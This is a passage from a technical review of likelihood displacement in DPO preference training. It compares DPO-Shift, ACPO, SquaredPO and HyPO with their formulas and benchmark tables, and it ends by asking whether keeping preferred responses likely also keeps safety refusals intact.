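$$(1-s)\,\big(\langle g^+, g^-\rangle - \|g^-\|^2\big)$$

For Llama 3-8B on the UltraFeedback test set, the first quantity was positive for 71.4% of pairs, and the second was negative for 81.7%. Weakening the downward push therefore usually makes preferred responses more likely and the margin smaller. The 71.4% figure is also direct evidence that the gradients of paired responses usually overlap on a real dataset.

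Their experiments are consistent with this account. As *s* decreased, preferred responses became more likely and the model ranked fewer test pairs correctly. When the downward push was strengthened by only 5% (*s* = 1.05), Llama soon produced unreadable text. This supports the idea that the downward push causes the damage, though it was a single run.

Making the preferred responses more likely didn't reliably improve the model's answers. With *s* at 0.95, perplexity on the preferred test responses was 4.5, compared with 19.0 for DPO (lower perplexity means the model finds the text more likely). But the table shows no gain at this setting on MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations scored from 1 to 10.

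| Training | Llama 3-8B | Qwen 2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned starting model | 5.64 | 5.88 |
| DPO-Shift, *s* = 0.5 | 6.12 | 6.15 |
| DPO-Shift, *s* = 0.8 | 6.73 | 6.87 |
| DPO-Shift, *s* = 0.9 | 6.74 | 6.73 |
| DPO-Shift, *s* = 0.95 | 6.44 | 6.88 |
| DPO | 6.51 | 6.88 |

Yang and colleagues tried 16 ways of setting *s* for each model, including schedules that changed it during training. Seven of them beat DPO with Llama and three did with Qwen, so the best scores may be partly due to luck. DPO-Shift did better in direct comparisons with DPO when *s* was close to 1. But the judge in those comparisons also considered how close each answer was to the dataset's preferred response, which favors a method that keeps such responses likely.

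The other two losses did worse in the AlpacaEval 2 tests of Pang and colleagues, with win rates of 8.5% for the supervised term and 4.0% for DPO-Positive, both below the starting model's 10.2%. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, however, found that the supervised term helped on mathematics. A preferred solution to a mathematics problem is usually worth imitating, but a preferred chat response may be only the better of two mediocre answers, and keeping its probability high can prevent the model from shifting to something better.

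### A balance that changes during training

A fixed weight can be too strong for one pair and too weak for another. *ACPO* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the downward push as training proceeds. Huang, Zhang and colleagues developed the method for models that process images and text, where both responses in a pair often name the same objects in the picture. They argue that penalizing the dispreferred response also lowers the probability of correct descriptions, and the model falls back on what usually appears in text.

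With $r^+$ and $r^-$ as the implicit rewards of the two responses, the ACPO loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ACPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(r^+ - \alpha\, r^-\big), \qquad \alpha = \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{r^+ - \delta\,(|y^+| + |y^-|)}{r^-},\; 0,\; 1\right)$$

Clipping keeps α between 0 and 1, and training treats α as a constant when computing the gradient. The term with δ is a target margin that grows with response length. Suppose the target is 2 and $r^-$ is negative, as it usually is once training is under way. Until the margin reaches 2, α is 1 and the loss behaves like DPO. If $r^+$ is 0.5 and $r^-$ is −3, α is 0.5, which halves the downward push. Once $r^+$ alone reaches 2, the downward push stops.

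The formula works less well when the dispreferred response has become more likely than it was at the start. Then $r^-$ is positive and α is zero until $r^+$ exceeds the target, so nothing pushes the dispreferred response's likelihood back down. Huang and colleagues limit their analysis to negative $r^-$.

The ACPO experiments used InternVL3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, trained on about 320,000 preference pairs. Many of the dispreferred responses were the model's descriptions of images it couldn't see properly or at all. The implicit reward of the preferred responses fell under DPO. ACPO reportedly reversed this decline and generally did better than other methods on tests of hallucination and general ability. These results fit the view that lowering the likelihood of dispreferred responses without a limit also lowers the likelihood of text they share with the preferred ones. But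 ACPO also adds a length-dependent target, which could improve results in other ways.

A preferred response's implicit reward can also decline without displacement. The reward is positive whenever the response is more likely under the trained model than under the reference model. If β is 0.1 and the reward rises to 2, then falls to 0.5, the response is still $e^5$, or about 148, times as likely as at the start. By the usual definition, displacement occurs only if the average reward ends below zero. A fix that flattens such a curve may therefore be preventing the loss of part of an earlier gain instead of displacement.

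### A divergence with its minimum in the right place

The DPO loss comes from an objective with a KL penalty, so another option is to start from a different penalty. An *f*-divergence has the general form

$$D_f(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, f\!\left(\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)$$

Choosing $f(t) = t\ln t$ gives the KL divergence. The derivation of DPO also works for other suitable functions, but the loss then uses the derivative $f'(t)$ instead of the log ratio.

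In February 2026, *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* identified two conditions on *f*. For the derivation to work, the slope of *f* must go to minus infinity as *t* approaches zero, assuming the slope has a limit there. This ensures that the best model gives every response a positive probability. To resist displacement, *f* must have its minimum at *t* = 1 or above.

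The second condition follows from the lack of control over unseen responses. A penalty that covers only the responses in the data leads to the same loss as one that covers every response. Suppose the penalty covers only seen responses, and some unseen response has a learned reward at least as high as that of any seen response. If a seen response's ratio *t* is above the value that minimizes *f*, moving probability from it to the unseen response can reduce the penalty without reducing the average reward, so the best model never leaves a seen response's ratio above that value.

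For KL, the slope of $t\ln t$ is $\ln t + 1$, so the minimum is at *t* = 1/*e*, or about 0.37. Every seen response, including the preferred one, therefore loses at least 63% of its probability. For χPO, which adds a chi-squared penalty to KL, the minimum is at 0.57 and the loss is at least 43%. If the minimum is at 1, the argument no longer implies that these probabilities must fall.

The proposed method, SquaredPO, uses $f(t) = (\ln t)^2/2$, which meets both conditions. Its loss is

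$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SquaredPO}} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{t^+}\log t^+ - \frac{\beta}{t^-}\log t^-\right)$$

This is DPO with a separate β for each response, which grows as the response becomes less likely. The table sets SquaredPO and χPO beside DPO in the Reddit-summary test described earlier, with win rates against the starting model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

| Passes over the data | SquaredPO | χPO | DPO |
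|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8% | 51.2% | 51.8% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 48.9% | 45.0% |
| 4 | 51.0% | 48.3% | 34.7% |

Preferred responses still became less likely under SquaredPO, but by much less than under DPO. Of the responses whose likelihood fell in the first pass, 4.21% kept falling in each of the next three under SquaredPO, compared with 99.63% under DPO. In a second test, with a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on UltraFeedback, the figures were 1.64% for SquaredPO and 35.57% for DPO.

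After several passes, the three methods rank in the same order as their minima, but smaller changes to the model could also explain the ranking. With β at 0.01, as in these runs, SquaredPO assigns a preference 90% probability once the dispreferred response's log-probability has fallen by about 4 nats, even if the preferred one's stays the same. DPO does so only after a change of about 220 nats. SquaredPO's gradient fades much sooner because dividing by a small $t^-$ magnifies the change. A win rate near 51% would also be expected from a model that had barely changed. Comparing the methods at equal KL distance would help separate the effect of the penalty's shape from that of its strength.

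SquaredPO has no extra setting to tune, but it needs a numerical safeguard because β/*t* can grow without limit. After one training pass, it scored about the same as DPO on general benchmarks. The proof shows only that the second condition is necessary for resisting displacement, not that it is sufficient. The theory also describes the best solutions rather than the path training takes, so it doesn't address gradient overlap.

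### A penalty on fresh responses

HyPO, the hybrid method that Song and colleagues proposed in 2024, restores the part of the objective that DPO leaves out. It keeps the DPO loss on stored pairs and adds a KL penalty that it estimates from fresh responses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{HyPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

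At each step, the model generates responses, and the penalty compares their probabilities with those under the reference model. If a response has become unusually likely, the penalty lowers its probability, even if the response appears in no preference pair. The two outcomes in the introductory example have equal DPO loss, but any positive λ favors the one without displacement because its KL divergence is smaller.

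The penalty described earlier raised both Pythia models' win rates on Reddit summaries, by 4.2 and 6.1 points, and lowered their KL distances. It adds no information about which responses people prefer, so these gains support the claim that DPO's lack of control over unseen responses hurts its results. They don't show that displacement itself caused the lower quality without the penalty, because the penalty limits every kind of movement away from the reference model.

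HyPO has to generate text during training, which DPO was designed to avoid. It still needs no reward model or new labels, whereas repeated DPO on fresh samples needs labels for every round. But because the fresh responses aren't scored, HyPO can't distinguish a harmful reply from a new way of refusing, and only discourages both from becoming much more likely than before.

### Whether preserving likelihood preserves safety

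The successful fixes point to two separate weaknesses. CHES filtering and DPO-Shift both reduce the harm from overlapping gradients, one by removing similar pairs and the other by weakening the downward push. HyPO instead limits what happens to responses outside the pairs. A method can address one weakness and leave the other, so a high likelihood for preferred responses doesn't guarantee that the remaining probability goes somewhere safe. Suppose a model changes as follows:

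| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred refusal | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Dispreferred refusal | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Other refusals | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Harmful replies | 0.10 | 0.25 |

The preferred refusal has become more likely, so there is no displacement, but the model now gives harmful replies two and a half times as often. Bounded DPO, which sets a minimum for the preferred response's probability, would not prevent this outcome either.

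Preserving likelihood isn't necessary for safety either. Filtering the SORRY-Bench pairs raised refusal rates even though preferred responses became less likely, and Cherednichenko and Klypa also saw safety improve when displacement occurred.

The best evidence for preserving likelihood comes from SORRY-Bench, where adding a supervised term kept both the likelihoods and the refusals from falling. But most of the preferred responses there were refusals, so the term also trained the models directly to refuse. The tests of DPO-Shift, MixDPO and SquaredPO measured general quality, and ACPO's focused on hallucinations and general image tasks, so they can't show which of these effects kept the models refusing. A better test would apply DPO-Positive or DPO-Shift to pairs in which both responses are refusals, then count how often the model complies with unsafe requests.
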